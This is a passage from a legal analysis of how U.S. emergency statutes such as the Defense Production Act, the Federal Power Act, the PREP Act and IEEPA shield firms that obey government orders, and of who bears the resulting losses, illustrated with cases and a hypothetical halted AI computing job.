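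According to the order, only one company produces the two substances in the United States. The order does not name the company, but the description fits Bayer, which owns the Roundup brand and has faced tens of thousands of claims that glyphosate causes cancer. If section 3 gave Bayer immunity from such claims, that immunity would be worth far more than any protection a manufacturer has received under section 707 so far.

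The producer's first point is that an executive order is an order. This one invokes the Defense Production Act, makes the findings that section 101 requires before the President can control a scarce material in the civilian market, and states that domestic producers "are required to comply with this order". A company that keeps producing is doing what the President wants, and section 707 protects acts that result even "indirectly" from compliance. On this view, Congress attached the immunity in advance to any order the President might issue under the Act, so it covers more conduct when he orders more, without his having enlarged the immunity itself.

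The argument is right about how the immunity grows. If the Secretary of Agriculture directed the producer to supply farm cooperatives first, a garden store chain that got no supplies as a result could not recover damages, and nobody would say that the Secretary had usurped Congress's power.

But this order requires almost nothing of a producer. Its instructions on priorities, allocations and rules are all addressed to the Secretary, and it sets no quantity, buyer or deadline. Even the sentence about compliance refers to 7 CFR part 789, the Agriculture Department's regulations for priorities and allocations, which work through rated orders and directives to particular firms. Until the Secretary issues one, a company selling weedkiller is running its business as it did before. *Buljic* and *Glenn* suggest that a judge might be skeptical of a firm that treats such a general policy as a command.

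If section 3 means more than this, it raises a constitutional objection. Congress created the immunity in section 707, and a president who extended it to conduct that no order required would be changing the law by himself. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A bar on state-law injury claims would also preempt state law, which under *Hencely* requires a basis in the Constitution or a valid statute.

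In the PREP Act, Congress expressly let a cabinet secretary create immunity by declaration. Section 707 grants no similar power, so the PREP Act is not a precedent here.

The order's closing provisions also count against the producer. Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and it creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States or "any other person", which includes a farmer who sues over his cancer. The producer could reply that it relies on section 707, not the executive order, but then section 3 of the order adds nothing to its case.

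The invalidity clause would not save section 3 either. The clause protects a firm for obeying an instruction that turns out to be unlawful. A sentence that grants immunity doesn't instruct the firm to do anything, so if the President lacked the power to grant that immunity, the clause does not preserve it.

On balance, the modest reading is much stronger. Under it, the producer gets the immunity the statute already offers, for whatever the government actually orders it to do. That would help little against the existing cancer claims. Exposure before February 18, 2026 cannot have resulted from compliance with an order of that date. Many plaintiffs complain that the label lacked a warning, and the order does not mention labels. Even for later sales under a rated order, it is unresolved whether section 707 covers injuries from a product at all.

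### The TikTok letters

The executive branch has also offered firms protection with no emergency statute behind it. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok. The law prohibited app stores and internet hosting companies from serving the app in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless a sale had gone through. The Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 for each user a company helps reach the app. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so a single provider could in theory owe around $850 billion.

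The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the ban took effect. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the pause several times during 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other service providers that they had broken no law and could continue to serve TikTok without incurring liability. In later letters, the department also said it was irrevocably giving up any claims it had against them for the period. It based these assurances on the President's constitutional powers over national security and foreign affairs. The letters became public in July 2025 after a Freedom of Information Act request.

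Section 707 would not have covered these companies. The government told Apple it could carry TikTok even though an act of Congress prohibited it, but did not order Apple to do so. Apple could have refused without penalty.

It is uncertain whether the letters would protect the providers from a later Attorney General. The providers could cite *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), in which a state commission told witnesses they could refuse to answer its questions and Ohio then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed most of the convictions because it would be unfair to punish people for relying on what officials had told them. The providers could also argue that the Justice Department is ordinarily allowed to abandon its own claims.

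A future government would argue that the power to drop a case does not include a power to suspend a statute, and that advice contrary to a statute does not normally bind the United States. It could cite *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), in which a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits because he had followed an official's mistaken advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to order the payment because Congress had not authorized it. The providers have a fairer claim than the welder, since he sought money from the Treasury and they would only be resisting a penalty. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, which is long enough for another administration to seek them.

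The letters are clearly weaker than section 707 in one respect, because an Attorney General can give up only the government's claims. The letters would not bar a suit by a provider's shareholders against its directors for exposing the company to such a risk, or a suit against the provider by a state under its own law. A compute provider that halted a customer's job relying on a similar letter would still have to answer the customer's claim for breach of contract.

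## Must the firm have acted in good faith or with care?

A firm that receives a valid emergency order can still carry it out carelessly, go further than it requires, or use it as cover for harming someone. Some statutes require a close link between the firm's act and the order, and otherwise disregard how the firm behaved. Others withhold protection from a firm that meant harm, took too little care or did not honestly rely on the order. The two approaches can give opposite results, because a firm may act out of spite while doing exactly what the order required, or make an honest mistake that has nothing to do with those requirements.

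### No test of intent or care

In the U.S. Code, the immunity sentence of section 707 does not mention good faith, negligence or motive. It requires only that the firm's act result from "compliance". A valve maker that thinks the Navy's rated order is foolish, or is glad to have a reason to drop the refinery, is protected as fully as one that fills the order out of patriotism.

When Congress wrote section 707 in 1950, an older statute on enemy property already protected people who acted in good faith under its orders, and the Supreme Court had discussed that protection in 1947, as the Ninth Circuit recounts in *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026). Congress could have used similar wording, so a court would have little reason to add a good-faith requirement now. However, the drafters may have left it out only because they were following the 1942 law they were replacing.

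Motive can still matter as evidence of what caused the loss. Suppose the valve maker had decided in February to stop serving the refinery, and the Navy's order arrived in March. The refinery can argue that the February decision caused the loss, in which case the order does not protect the valve maker.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also disregards intent, but its words "necessary to comply" give a plaintiff more grounds to challenge the firm's immunity. If a plant owner makes an honest mistake and runs a boiler for six hours longer than the order required, the statute does not cover the extra hours. It fully protects the owner for the required hours, even if the owner resented the pollution limit and wanted to exceed it anyway.

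A 2008 surveillance law leaves courts even less of the firm's conduct to examine. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, customers accused telephone companies of helping the National Security Agency eavesdrop without warrants (Willamette Law Online, 2011). They had been suing AT&T, Verizon and others for about two years when Congress added section 802 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in July 2008. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*, a court must promptly dismiss a civil suit against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of five grounds applies.

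PolicyRisk's *Procedures for Implementing Statutory Defenses* lists the grounds for a statutory defense. The company may have acted under a court order or under certain written certifications or official directives. It may have helped with a counterterrorism program that the President authorized between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, if it had a written request stating that the activity was lawful. The last ground is that the company gave no help.

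The court must accept a certification under the 2008 law if "substantial evidence" supports it (U.S. Code), a lenient standard. The court does not have to decide whether the company believed the request was lawful, and the company is equally protected however carefully it reviewed the request, even if it never read it. Unlike the Attorney General's letters about TikTok, the certification ends private suits, because Congress gave it that effect.

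The customers challenged the law as unconstitutional, but the Ninth Circuit rejected their challenge in December 2011. It held that section 802 did not violate due process or Articles I and III of the Constitution, which concern the powers of Congress and the courts, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al.* (2011). In a companion case, other customers argued that the law took their property by wiping out their claims. According to FindLaw's *In re NSA Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), the same court affirmed the dismissal of that case for lack of jurisdiction, so the ruling does not settle the takings question.

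### Willful misconduct under the PREP Act

The PREP Act makes the defendant's state of mind relevant, but only for conduct close to deliberate wrongdoing. An injured person can overcome the immunity by proving willful misconduct. Under the U.S. Code, this means that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Under the Act, this standard is harder to meet than negligence "in any form or recklessness".

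A nurse who misreads a label and gives a double dose keeps the immunity despite being negligent. So does a nurse who skips the allergy questions because the line is long, even though that may be reckless. A clinic manager who knowingly uses a contaminated batch of vaccine to collect a fee for each dose might lose it.

The claimant must prove willful misconduct separately against each defendant by clear and convincing evidence. This is a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a claimant need only show that her account is more likely true than not. She must also prove that the misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which means an injury that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. A business that has only lost money therefore cannot use the exception, even if the misconduct was willful.

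The procedure also favors the defendant. The Congressional Research Service explains that the claimant must first apply to a government compensation program and cannot sue if she accepts its money. She can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Her complaint must be sworn and must detail each act of misconduct. She must also file certified medical records and an affidavit in which a doctor who did not treat her states that the product caused the injury. Three judges consider any motion to dismiss the case or to decide it without a trial.

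The claimant cannot demand documents or testimony from the company until the court has ruled on a motion to dismiss. This is a serious obstacle, because she has to describe the company's wrongful purpose in detail, and the best evidence of what a company knew is usually in its own files. If the court denies the motion, the company can appeal at once.

Two further rules narrow the exception. A person who runs or staffs a program has not committed willful misconduct if she followed the Secretary's directions or recommendations and health officials received notice of any relevant serious injury within seven days of her learning of it. For conduct that federal drug or public health law regulates, the exception applies to a manufacturer or distributor only if the government has brought an enforcement action and obtained a remedy such as a conviction, a recall or a payment. Officials who decide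 not to act against a manufacturer therefore also protect it from patients' lawsuits, much as an Attorney General's certification protects a telephone company from its customers' lawsuits.

### Gross negligence in a grid attack

Firms lose protection more easily under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers attacks on the grid. Under the Energy Department's rule, *Liability exemptions* (10 CFR 205.390), the exemptions do not apply to a firm that carries out an emergency order "in a grossly negligent manner". The claimant need not prove that anyone had a wrongful purpose.

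The utility in the earlier example, which had to disconnect a substation during a malware attack, keeps its exemption if its engineers plan the switching but misjudge the load on a nearby line. It may lose the exemption if it leaves the switching to an untrained employee and that employee ignores a series of alarms.

The statute is less definite than the rule. The *FAST Act* (2015), which created section 215A, provides only that nothing in the liability provisions shall "require dismissal of a cause of action" against a grossly negligent firm. A grossly negligent utility could argue that it loses only early dismissal and can still rely on the exemption at trial. The department's reading makes more sense, because if the exemption survived to the end of the case, proving gross negligence would only cause delay.

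The exclusion restores only the liability that the exemptions removed. If the utility injures a worker during the switching, he doesn't need the exclusion, because section 215A never barred his claim. He can win by proving ordinary negligence, if workers' compensation law lets him sue.

The department's 2018 Federal Register rule also encourages a firm to seek immediate clarification if an order is unclear or conflicts with existing rules or the grid's technical limits. The rule does not make this a condition of the exemption, but a utility that guessed at an order's meaning when it could have called the department would find it harder to show that it had acted with care.

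### Good faith under sanctions law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President impose sanctions in response to unusual and extraordinary foreign threats. Its protection for private parties, at 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3), has two sentences. The first, which does not mention good faith, makes compliance with a direction a "full acquittance and discharge" of the firm's obligation, to the extent of the compliance (U.S. Code). If officials direct a bank to transfer a sanctioned depositor's $1 million to a government account, the bank no longer owes the depositor that money.

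The second sentence is broader but requires good faith. It bars liability in any court for anything a person does or omits in good faith "in connection with the administration of" the Act, or "pursuant to and in reliance on" the Act or a direction under it.

*Nia* shows how courts apply the second sentence. Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, had a Bank of America credit card. Sanctions rules prohibit banks from serving people who ordinarily live in Iran, unless those people are outside the country. To avoid breaking these rules by accident, the bank periodically required citizens of Iran and similarly sanctioned countries to prove where they were. In 2019 its letters wrongly listed an immigration form as permanent proof of residence. Nia sent the form, but the bank treated it as temporary proof. He sent it again, then ignored a further request because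 he thought it was a mistake. The bank closed his account in October.

Nia sued under federal and state laws, including laws against discrimination, and argued that IEEPA protects only actions that the sanctions rules compel. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because "pursuant to" meant "in accordance with" or "by reason of" when Congress passed the Act in 1977, and neither phrase implies compulsion. The court found it sufficient that the Treasury's guidance allowed banks to treat citizenship as a risk factor. A bank can therefore rely on IEEPA for precautions that were useful but not necessary for compliance. Such precautions would fail the test in section 202(c).

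The court also found no evidence of bad faith. The confusion over the form looked like an honest mistake, and the bank had warned Nia months ahead that his proof would expire. Nia cited seven consumer complaints and criticism from two senators and an advocacy group, but the court said other people's disapproval was not evidence of the bank's own dishonesty. The bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016, so a handful of errors did not suggest a dishonest policy. After *Nia*, a claimant needs evidence from inside the firm, such as a message admitting that the sanctions were a pretext.

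### Reasonable good faith in communications law

The Stored Communications Act limits what telephone and internet companies may reveal about their customers. A company that reveals too much can defend itself under 18 U.S.C. § 2707(e), which makes "good faith reliance" on a warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or statutory authorization a complete defense. The list also includes certain requests from government bodies and police officers. A company that acts on such a request is in a better position than a manufacturer that acts on one and must rely on section 707.

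The Fifth Circuit's *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.* (2017) arose from a house fire in Louisiana. The couple who lived there put it out at about 6:30 in the morning and told the police they suspected Matthew Alexander, a former employee of the husband's company. At three that afternoon, a detective called Verizon to ask where Alexander's phone had been that day, and said he did not need its current location. Verizon sent him a form for emergencies. The detective ticked the box for danger of death or serious injury, wrote that someone had set the house on fire with victims inside, and certified that his answers were true. Within about an hour and a quarter of his call, Verizon gave him location, call and text-message records going back three days, but not the contents of any message.

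A state judge later found that no emergency had justified getting the records without a warrant, and excluded them from Alexander's criminal case. Alexander sued Verizon for $5 million, but lost without a trial because the form's contents were enough to decide the case. The Act lets a company release such records if it believes in good faith that an emergency requires it, and the Fifth Circuit held that Verizon had no duty to check what the detective had certified.

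Courts disagree about what good faith means in this Act. The Fifth Circuit requires only that the company's conduct be objectively reasonable, and it read earlier decisions of the Seventh and Tenth Circuits the same way. In *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2013), the Ninth Circuit added a subjective element, under which a company loses the defense if it actually knew that a subpoena was invalid, even if the subpoena looked valid.

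The Ninth Circuit's approach comes from the good-faith defense for officials in civil rights cases, which once depended partly on what the official believed. The Supreme Court has since made that defense purely objective, so the Fifth Circuit saw no reason to keep the older version for telephone companies. It also feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from helping in emergencies.

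The choice between an objective test and a test of actual belief affects how freely a firm's staff can discuss an order. Suppose a company's lawyer emails a colleague, "I think this order is illegal," and a court later agrees. Under an objective test, the email hardly matters if a reasonable firm would have obeyed. Under a test of actual belief, a customer who sues will demand the firm's internal messages, and the firm could lose its defense because of the email. But an objective test may also protect a firm that believed it was breaking the law, if its conduct would have looked reasonable to an outsider.

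### Testing the standards on a halted computing job

Suppose Congress copied each of these standards into a law on halting computing jobs. An agency uses it to order the compute provider from the earlier example to stop the AI developer's job for ten days, and the provider mishandles the order.

In one version, an engineer mistypes an account number and stops the wrong customer's job, which runs on 5,000 chips. Nobody notices for two days. At $3 per chip-hour, that customer loses $720,000 worth of computing.

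In another, the provider stops the right job, but its staff fail to record the end date printed on the order. They honestly believe the order is still in force and restart the job five days late, which costs the developer a further $7.2 million worth of computing.

In the last version, the order tells the provider to free 20,000 chips without naming a customer. The provider also builds its own AI models. It stops a competitor's job to hold that firm back, although another customer had offered to pause a job of the same size.

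| Standard | Wrong customer | Late restart | Harm to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (section 707) | Probably denies protection | Denies | Protects, except against antitrust claims |
| Necessary to comply (section 202(c)) | Denies | Denies | Uncertain |
| Attorney General's certification (2008 surveillance law) | Depends on the certification | Depends on the certification | Depends on the certification |
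| No willful misconduct (PREP Act) | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Necessary to comply, without gross negligence (section 215A) | Denies | Denies | Uncertain |
| Good faith (IEEPA) | Probably protects | Probably protects | Probably denies, if the rival can prove the motive |
| Reasonable good faith (Stored Communications Act) | Probably denies | Denies | Probably protects |

The customer whose job the provider stopped by mistake has a good claim under the standards that depend on the order's terms, because stopping that job was not necessary to carry out the order. The provider could argue under section 707 that the loss resulted "indirectly" from an effort to comply, but it had not yet complied, since the developer's job was still running. The outcome would differ if the provider had stopped the right job and doing so had crashed the other customer's, because the crash would then be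 an indirect result of compliance.

A typing error is ordinary negligence, so it would not trigger an exception for gross negligence. The provider still loses under section 215A's standard, because the protection also requires the act to be necessary. The PREP Act's standard easily protects the provider. In *Cowen v. Walgreen*, a pharmacy that gave a customer the wrong vaccine kept its immunity. *Nia* also helps the provider under IEEPA's standard, but less than it may seem to, because the bank's policy properly applied to Nia and the error concerned his paperwork, whereas the order here had nothing to do with this customer. Under the Stored Communications Act's standard, an order that names one account gives no reasonable basis for stopping another.

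If the agency had typed the wrong account number, the provider would have followed the order exactly. Every standard in the table that depends on the provider's own conduct would then protect it, unless it had noticed the error and said nothing.

In the late restart, the staff honestly believed the order still applied, which probably satisfies IEEPA's standard. But they were careless about a date stated in the order, so their reliance was not reasonable. Under the compliance and necessity tests, neither their honesty nor their carelessness matters, because after the tenth day there was no order to obey. The provider could still claim protection for part of the delay. If checking the machines and reloading the job would have taken two days anyway, those two days result from the original halt.

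The table applies only the PREP Act's conduct standard. The Act also limits immunity to the period set in a declaration, so a firm that acts too late can lose immunity without any misconduct. But every declaration must allow a reasonable extra period for winding down. A similar period in a law on computing would cover the time needed to restart a job.

The rival has the most sympathetic case but some of the weakest legal arguments. Under section 707's wording, the provider complied with the order by freeing the chips, whatever its motive, so the rival loses its contract claim and has to rely on antitrust law, which section 708 preserves. Under the necessity tests, the rival can argue that the provider didn't need to stop its job because another customer had volunteered. The provider will answer that it had to stop one of the jobs and that the order let it choose which. An exception for gross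 negligence fits poorly because the provider acted deliberately, though a court would be reluctant to treat intended harm more leniently than careless harm.

The rival cannot meet the PREP Act's standard. It probably cannot prove the second part of the definition, because the order gave the provider a legal justification, and its lost computing job is not a physical injury.

IEEPA's standard gives the rival its best chance, but the Act does not define good faith. If the term means an honest belief that the order permits the act, a spiteful provider may well have held one. In *Nia*, though, the Ninth Circuit looked for a lack of good faith "motivating" the bank's policy, which suggests that a firm's purpose counts too. The rival would still need proof of that purpose, such as a message from an executive explaining why the provider turned down the volunteer.

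That message would be of little use under the Fifth Circuit's reading of the Stored Communications Act, because an order to free any 20,000 chips makes it objectively reasonable to free these particular chips, whatever the executive wanted. If Congress copied that Act's defense word for word, the rival might also lose its antitrust claim, because the defense applies to actions under "any other law".

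## Who bears the loss when the firm is immune?

When a firm is immune, people who lose money because it obeyed a government order can't recover their losses from it. If a valve shop serves the Navy first and a refinery has to shut a unit for lack of valves, section 707 of the Defense Production Act leaves the refinery to pay for the shutdown. Whether the shop breaks even depends on what the Navy pays it.

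An emergency order can cost the firm money, deprive its customers of what they contracted for, and injure other people. Immunity affects only the customers and the injured, because the firm's own costs give nobody a claim against it. To recover those costs, the firm needs a separate rule that makes someone else pay.

| Statute | The firm's own costs | Customers' losses | Other people's injuries |
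|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707 | The government pays for what it buys, but nothing for an allocation | The customer bears them | Unsettled: either the firm or the injured person |
| Section 202(c) | Other users of the grid pay, if FERC approves | The firm, unless its contract or the common law excuses it | The firm, except for claims under environmental law |
| PREP Act | No payment | The customer, if the loss relates to someone's use of the product | A federal program pays for some serious injuries, and the injured person bears the rest |

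### Paying for a grid order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act has the most developed rule on the firm's own costs. If the parties affected by an order can't agree on terms, the energy regulator FERC may set terms that it finds "just and reasonable", including what one party must pay another. The Act also requires wholesale electricity prices to be "just and reasonable", which broadly means that a utility may recover its prudent costs and a fair return, but may not overcharge. The money comes from other parties, not the Treasury, so the Department of Energy can issue an order without paying for it.

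The heaviest test of this rule has been the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which the department has kept open since May 2025. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, sells the plant's power in a market run by the regional grid operator, MISO. The cost of obeying is what Consumers spends on the plant minus what it earns from selling the power. CMS Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report by Consumers' parent company, put that net cost at $259 million through June 30, 2026, after $239 million in market revenue. That amounts to a total cost of almost $500 million in 13 months and a shortfall of about $640,000 a day.

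The shortfall has grown from about $470,000 a day during the first 90-day order, or $42 million in total, to an average of about $690,000 a day over the following ten months. The plant cost slightly less per day to run in the later months, but it earned much less, probably because the first order covered the summer, when power usually sells for more.

Michigan's attorney general put the additional cost at $295 million in September (Michigan Public, *Emergency order for West Michigan coal plant set to expire again*, 2026). By late October the company put it at more than $300 million (Martucci, *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center 'progress' after midterms*, 2026), and Walton reported the same figure in mid-November. The company's figure is almost certainly net of revenue, since its spending before subtracting revenue had passed $300 million long before then.

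Consumers asked FERC in June 2025 to spread the shortfall across MISO's North and Central regions, which cover much of the Midwest, arguing that all of them should pay because the department had declared an emergency there. FERC agreed in August 2025 and told MISO to rewrite its rules. Collecting the money has been slower. FERC rejected MISO's first version in March 2026, and MISO submitted another in April. Consumers Energy (2026) had meanwhile asked for the $42 million from the first order, including the costs of two small co-owners of one of the plant's three units. When CMS Energy published its report in late July, FERC had not approved the new version or the request.

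If FERC approves them, utilities in the two regions will pay and will normally pass the cost on to households and businesses. Customers in Wisconsin alone faced an estimated $117 million in costs over several years (Kiefer, 2026, *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*).

Whether the whole region or only Consumers' own customers should pay is still in dispute. Those customers have a reasonable complaint about paying alone. As *The President and the Power Grid* notes, the company had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars replacing the plant's output, so they would be paying for both the plant and its replacement. But customers elsewhere in the region, such as households in Wisconsin, did not ask for the plant either. FERC's method is fair only if the plant protects the region from a shortage. When the D.C. Circuit set aside the first order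 in September 2026, it found that the department had failed to show this.

That ruling creates a problem for Consumers' claim to compensation. Section 202(c)(5) preserves a firm's environmental immunity after a court rejects an order, but it does not mention compensation. Opponents can argue that FERC has no power to set terms for carrying out an order that a court has set aside, and the $42 million request relates entirely to that order. Consumers can answer that it spent the money when the law required it to, and that a utility should not have to pay for the department's mistake. Consumers has the fairer argument, but the text supports compensation less clearly than it supports immunity. The headline of Kiefer's article may be premature, because the department has asked for a rehearing and the court has not set aside the six later orders.

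The net figure of $259 million is the better measure of what the orders added to the public's costs, though it leaves out any effect that Campbell's output had on market prices. Earthjustice, which represents groups challenging the Campbell order, points out that consumers also pay the market revenue that offsets the plant's costs. Counting that revenue puts the burden nearer $500 million, but this overstates the extra cost, because the same consumers would have bought the power from other plants if Campbell had closed, possibly at a higher price.

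FERC went further in October 2026, when it ruled that the owner of a coal unit at Centralia, Washington, was entitled to payment under a 90-day order even though the unit had produced no power (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*). The order had cost nearly $20 million. FERC rejected the owner's plan for collecting the money and held that only utilities in the Northwest should pay. So a firm can recover the cost of standing ready from the region that supposedly benefits.

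In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO sought $38 million from customers for the first three months of a similar order (Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *NIPSCO seeks $38M from customers for first 3 months of forced coal*). CBS News reported that environmental groups put the cost to ratepayers of all the orders that have kept fossil-fuel plants open, in six states, at more than $600 million. The department pays none of this from its own budget, so it has little financial reason to stop renewing the orders.

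The compensation rule also does little for people outside the electricity system. The demolition company in the earlier example, whose crews sat idle because an order kept a plant open, would still have to sue the utility under their contract. If the company won, the utility could try to include the damages in its compliance costs. If FERC accepted that the utility had been prudent to sign the contract, electricity customers would pay for the idle crews.

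### No indemnity under the Defense Production Act

A firm that fills a rated order under the Defense Production Act normally needs no special rule to cover its own costs, because the government or its contractor pays for what it supplies. Suppose a valve shop fills a Navy order with 80 valves that a refinery had agreed to buy. If the Navy pays $500 per valve, the shop receives the same $40,000 the refinery would have paid. If the refinery then has to buy 80 valves elsewhere at $700 each, it loses $16,000. Section 707 prevents it from recovering that loss from the shop, and the Act does not require the Navy to cover it.

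A firm that has to pay for someone's injury is in a worse position. Hercules, which had paid about $18.8 million toward the Agent Orange settlement, and the Thompson company asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court ruled against both in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

The companies could recover only under a contract that the government had made expressly or that a court could infer from its conduct. The government had not expressly promised to reimburse them, so they argued that it had made two implied promises. One came from the long-standing rule that a buyer who supplies detailed specifications warrants that they are adequate. The Court held that this warranty covers problems in performing the contract, such as a bridge that cannot stand if built to the buyer's plans, but not lawsuits that third parties bring years after delivery.

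The other was a promise to indemnify the companies, which they wanted the Court to infer because the government had compelled them and controlled the product. The Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. An indemnity against future lawsuits has no upper limit, so an official who agreed to one would usually break that law. The Court would not infer a promise that officials had no authority to make. The Court also noted that Congress had passed detailed statutes allowing agencies to indemnify certain contractors, which would be pointless if an indemnity arose automatically from the circumstances of a sale.

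Thompson also relied on section 707, but the Court answered that the section gives immunity, not indemnity. When Congress gives a firm a defense, it does not promise to reimburse the firm if the defense fails. This reasoning holds no matter which claims section 707 covers.

Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justice O'Connor. He thought the companies should have a chance to prove at trial that the government had implicitly accepted the risk when it compelled them to make a product to its specifications. The dissent is more persuasive on fairness. A company that freely sells a dangerous product can charge for the risk or refuse the work, and Thompson had tried to refuse. But a court that inferred such promises would be spending public money without Congress's consent, and the majority was right that its jurisdiction did not extend to claims based only on fairness.

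After *Hercules*, the United States does not pay for an injury under either reading of section 707. The injured person bears the loss if the section is read broadly, and the firm bears it if the section is read narrowly. For the government to pay, the firm needs a written indemnity from an agency with statutory power to give one. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets certain agencies indemnify firms against unusually hazardous risks. Without an indemnity, a firm bears even the cost of establishing its immunity, since parties in American courts generally pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose.

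### The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program

Of the three statutes, only the PREP Act offers money to people whose claims it bars. The Health Resources and Services Administration, an agency of the health department, runs the Act's Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which pays for serious physical injuries and deaths that a covered product directly caused. According to ASPR, an injury is serious if it warranted hospitalization, whether or not the person was hospitalized, or led to a significant loss of function or a disability.

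The immunity covers many more kinds of loss than the program, which does not pay for emotional harm, property damage, business interruption or medical monitoring on their own. A man who spends two sleepless weeks worrying about a contaminated vaccine but never falls ill can recover nothing from the manufacturer or the program.

A claimant must apply within one year of receiving the product, so someone whose illness appears after 13 months is too late. The separate federal program for routine vaccines generally allows three years from the first symptom. It also pays for pain and suffering and lawyers' fees, which the countermeasures program does not.

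The PREP Act requires claimants to have "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. Showing that the injury came soon after vaccination is not enough. The health department can make the task easier by publishing a table of injuries that it will presume a product caused if they appear within a stated time, as it did for pandemic flu vaccines. For any other injury, the claimant needs research that links it to the product. Such research is likely to be scarcest for new products, which the PREP Act exists largely to bring into use quickly.

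A successful claimant receives reasonable medical expenses, some lost wages or both, and certain survivors can receive a death benefit. The program pays only if Congress has appropriated the money, and it covers only what other payers do not. If a woman has a hospital bill of $60,000 and her insurer covers $52,000, the program can pay her at most the remaining $8,000 of the bill. A well-insured person with a short illness may therefore gain little from applying, while an uninsured person with a permanent disability has much to gain.

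The program was small until COVID-19. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the program received about 500 claims in its first decade and then more than 13,000 over COVID-19 products. By June 2024 the program had decided only about a quarter of all claims and had paid fewer than 20 of those concerning COVID-19. Most claimants had therefore received nothing years after the first vaccinations. The low number of payments does not show that the program rejected thousands of valid claims, because many claimants missed the deadline or sent no medical records, and an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause.

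A claimant can do little about delay. If the program has not made a final decision within 240 days, she may go to court, but only with a claim for willful misconduct that meets the PREP Act's other requirements. A claimant who alleges that a nurse was careless has to wait. If the program denies a claim, the claimant can ask the agency to reconsider, but the Act bars courts from reviewing the outcome.

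In 2023, people who said that COVID-19 vaccines had injured them challenged these arrangements in a federal court in Louisiana. They argued that the program denies due process because claimants get no hearing, cannot demand evidence from manufacturers and cannot appeal to a judge. They also argued that the PREP Act takes away the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial in civil cases.

The government's best precedent is *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal cap on the liability of nuclear power companies. The Court considered the compensation fund that Congress had provided in exchange a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, and it doubted that the Constitution required any substitute. If it requires none, the challengers' complaints that the countermeasures program is not generous enough fail, because Congress could have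 barred the claims and offered nothing. If the Constitution does require a reasonable substitute, the program is vulnerable, because it pays few claimants, whereas Congress had committed to act if the nuclear fund ran out of money.

The complaint about procedure does not depend on that question. Once Congress has promised benefits to people who meet stated conditions, the Due Process Clause ordinarily requires a fair way of deciding who meets them. A court could therefore order the agency to hear claimants properly without restoring any lawsuit against a manufacturer. The jury argument looks weaker, because if Congress may abolish a claim for damages, no claim remains for a jury to try.

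### Constitutional compensation for an order to stop

Where no statute provides payment, a firm or its customer can sue the United States, arguing that the order was a taking. But it is uncertain whether the Constitution requires compensation when the government only orders a business to stop.

The plaintiff in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) was a customer with a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. In 1917, before Allegheny had delivered any, the government requisitioned the company's entire 1918 production of steel plate and told it not to perform the contract. Omnia sued the government for the value of its lost bargain.

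The Supreme Court accepted that a contract is property, but held that the government had not taken Omnia's. It had taken the steel, which made the contract worthless. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," the Court wrote. Omnia would have had a much better case if the government had taken its place under the contract and bought the steel at the contract price.

The Court's practical concern in drawing this distinction was that any wartime requisition upsets a chain of contracts. A shipyard that loses its steel cannot deliver ships, and the shipping line then cannot carry cargo. If everyone along the chain could claim, the government might owe several times the value of the steel. Under *Omnia*, only the owner of the steel can claim. The distinction can still seem artificial to a customer who loses the same amount either way.

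*United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) concerned the firm that had received the order. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the closure of gold mines it considered nonessential. The Board wanted to save scarce equipment and move the miners to copper and other metals needed for the war, not to acquire the gold or the mines. The order lasted until 1945, and the owners sought compensation for the years they could not operate.

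The mine owners lost in the Supreme Court. The majority stressed that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and it called the order a temporary regulation of the kind that war makes necessary. The owners still had their mines and their gold when the war ended. Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the order had the same practical effect as temporary government possession of the mines.

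Seven years earlier, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, the Court had allowed a coal company to recover for a temporary seizure. The government took over the company's mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, but left its managers to run it under federal direction. The company won $2,241 for wage increases that the government had made it pay, even though the seizure hardly changed how the mine operated. The gold companies recovered nothing for mines that stood idle for more than two years. Harlan had good reason to think that the result depended too much on the form of the government's action.

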